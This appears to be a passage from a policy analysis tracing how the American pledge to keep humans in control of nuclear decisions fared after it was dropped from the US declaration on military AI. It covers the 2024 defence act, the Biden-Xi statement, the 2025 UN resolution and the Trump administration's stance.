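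Depp also found the omission "understandable" because so many non-nuclear states were hesitant. That is fair if Washington had to choose between the clause and a broad membership. The declaration's other measures cover software that armed forces buy every year, so losing dozens of endorsements over a sentence that mostly repeated existing policy would have been a mistake. It is less clear that Washington had to choose, because nobody is known to have offered the hesitant governments a version of the clause that mentioned disarmament.

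### The American pledge after November 2023

The record since the removal does not suggest that it was an early sign of Washington backing away from human control of its own nuclear weapons, although the wording of the pledge has varied.

In December 2024 a version of the clause became law in section 1638 of the annual defence act. Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, by the advocacy group CAIP, lists the safeguards that the section mentions: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The item on validating messages improves on the February clause, which covered the transmission of a launch order only by implication. But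 the section has no equivalent of the word "informing" in that clause. Encode, another advocacy group, which helped develop the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation.

The section's legal force is doubtful. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the official heading, which begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion. The section's operative verb is "should". A president who ignored it would probably not break the law, though doing so would be embarrassing.

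The pledge faced a harder test after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his administration kept it rather than discarding it along with other Biden policies. On 31 October 2025 France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that they stood by their "long-standing commitment" to human control. They repeated the sentence from their 2022 working paper, including "informing", nearly two years after the United States had removed these words from its declaration.

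In March 2026, testimony by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, raised further doubt about whether the promise to keep a human in the loop still held. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported that he told a Senate committee he had no plans for a new review because the first Trump administration's policy was "very good". He was referring to the 2018 review, but the promise came from the Biden administration's 2022 review. The second Trump administration settled the matter two months later in its national report for the NPT Review Conference. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised in the report that the United States would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop, both for "informing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons and for carrying them out.

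The 2026 wording is close to that of 2022 but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". This could make the promise stronger, because officials can no longer exempt a program by saying its work is not critical. It could also make the promise weaker, because the old wording required a human in the loop for every critical action, while a single officer somewhere between the satellite and the president might satisfy the new one. There seems to be no public explanation of the change, and someone may just have been shortening a long sentence.

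| Date | Statement | Does it cover the information that reaches the leader? | Does it cover carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 and February 2023 | Joint working paper; nuclear clause | Yes | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | No | No, only the decision |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 | Not expressly | Yes, including validation of messages |
| October 2025 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Yes | Yes |
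| May 2026 | US national report | Yes | Yes, including an order to stop |

None of these promises is verifiable. Satellites cannot show whether an officer questions a computer's alert before passing it on, though Kimball suggests that governments could use their own satellites and sensors to check a freeze on missile launchers. The closest thing to a check is a review by the state concerned. In Geneva, Bell described Failsafe, an independent review ordered by Congress of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and related systems. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that states repeat such reviews as AI develops, to test whether people can still interrupt or override automated processes. These reviews could find real faults, but Russia and China would have to trust the results without being able to check them.

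The half of the pledge about "informing" matters more as the armed forces adopt more AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Kimball quotes the statement as a warning. People may well be checking the results, so the statement does not show that anyone has broken the pledge, but outsiders have no way of finding out whether anyone has.

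The pledge is still credible as a statement of intent, because administrations of both parties have made it and Congress has backed part of it. Keeping the clause in the declaration would have repeated the pledge without adding a way to verify it.

### Asking Russia and China for the same pledge

Paul Dean's press briefing in May 2024 shows how the removal made things difficult for American diplomats. When asked about AI in nuclear command, he said the declaration exemplified "the way forward", according to the U.S. State Department transcript, even though the declaration no longer mentioned the subject. He later cited the separate pledge with Britain and France, and said that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation".

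Neither China nor Russia appears to have objected that the United States had just dropped this commitment from a text it was offering to its own friends. If they had, the United States would have had a good answer, because Dean was asking two nuclear-armed states to match what three others had promised about their own weapons. That request did not depend on whether states without nuclear weapons, such as Malta or Singapore, had agreed to the same sentence.

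In the wider talks, the five recognised nuclear powers had failed to agree on four proposals by Jake Sullivan, only one of which was to keep a human in the loop. Bell listed the others as crisis channels between the capitals, advance notice of missile launches, and openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets. The declaration had nothing to do with launch notices or budgets, so the missing clause is unlikely to have held up the talks.

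China accepted a version of the pledge a year after the removal. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the February clause. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in an October 2025 commentary that the two presidents addressed the decision on use but not AI in the command systems that lead up to it. Under their wording, nobody would have to check an AI-generated attack alert or ranking of responses, as long as a person made the final choice.

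It is doubtful that Washington would have obtained broader wording from Xi if the nuclear clause had still been in the declaration, with more than fifty other governments behind it. Some 60 governments had endorsed the full sentence in Seoul two months before Lima, and China had declined to join them. In Lima, China agreed to a statement that left out "informing". It may have had other objections to the Seoul text, but broad international support for the full sentence did not persuade it to adopt that wording.

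Other nuclear-armed states have since made their own statements, which the Arms Control Association collects. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for humans to bear "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Depp had expected Russia to resist because it favours nuclear systems that blur the line of human control, but Russia reported to the 2026 NPT Review Conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The Association counts all five recognised nuclear powers, India and Pakistan as supporters of the principle, and lists no such statement by Israel or North Korea.

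Rival governments have moved towards the pledge since the State Department removed it from the declaration, but they have done so separately and in their own words, without agreeing on a common text. The P5 talks, which Depp recommended as the best place for the clause, have not produced a common text either. Liang and Flatoff, in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, saw no signs of progress in those talks before the 2026 conference, which then ended without an agreed outcome for the third consecutive time. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

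### The General Assembly takes up the subject

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico, a TPNW party, put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands that human control and oversight be "maintained over command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

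In February 2023 the United States asked every state to endorse human control of nuclear decisions, but it later voted against a demand for human control that 118 states supported. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it (RSIS, 2026), while China, India and Pakistan did not.

The vote looks worse than it was. In a joint statement, the three Western nuclear powers repeated their 2022 pledge and said they voted no because the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This is partly right, because the text mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, and not more accurate warning of an attack. The resolution's demand was also broader than the pledge, since it applied to nuclear command systems as a whole and not only to critical actions. The three governments did not raise that objection, although it would have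 been a better reason for voting no.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote on AI in nuclear command to Trump's wish for "global dominance" in the technology. That cannot be the whole explanation, because America's nuclear-armed allies Britain and France voted the same way and gave the same reason. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5. The United States voted against it, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list Britain and France among its co-sponsors.

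The way the resolution credits the 2022 sentence may reflect a loss of American standing. Its drafters quoted most of the sentence, including "informing", but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had co-written it and had been the first to ask the rest of the world to adopt it. They credited the United States, together with China, with the narrower Lima statement. The drafters may simply have wanted to avoid naming the same country twice, but the American role would have been harder to overlook if the sentence had still been in a declaration that more than fifty states had endorsed.

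The resolution also bears on Depp's view that the omission was understandable. Mexico's draft asked for human control without seeming to approve of nuclear weapons, mainly by adding "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each demand. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted in favour "not as a license for any use or threat of use". The phrase need not have troubled Washington much in 2023, since the three Western powers told the committee in 2025 that they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Such wording might therefore have saved the clause, though perhaps not in time for the launch.

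### The declaration under the Trump administration

Since January 2025 the administration's attitude has weakened the declaration more than the missing clause did. On 5 February 2026, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding commitment to 20 principles, although Washington had supported the texts of both earlier summits. The principles described in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) resembled the declaration's own. They included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, training for operators, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The article, a Reuters report, gives no American reason for the refusal. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint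 agreements, but this does not explain why the United States itself stayed out.

American votes at the United Nations changed in the same way. The United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration. In its *Explanation of vote* on the general military AI resolution, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI, including by the military. As evidence it cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, the two main sources of the declaration's text, but not the declaration itself.

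It is odd that the delegation did not mention the declaration, because it also said that it welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN". The declaration is a non-binding American text whose members meet outside the UN, so a government that still valued it would have had good reason to mention it at that point.

The administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration. RSIS reported in October 2025 that Washington had not rescinded it but was paying little attention to its principles, and Kimball said in July 2026 that diplomatic efforts to advance them had stalled. Both are outside observers, and there seems to be no public official statement reaffirming or abandoning the declaration. In late 2026, the report to the NPT conference gave foreign officials a recent answer on whether the United States kept people in control of its nuclear decisions,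 but for the declaration's ten measures they had to rely on assurances from the previous administration.
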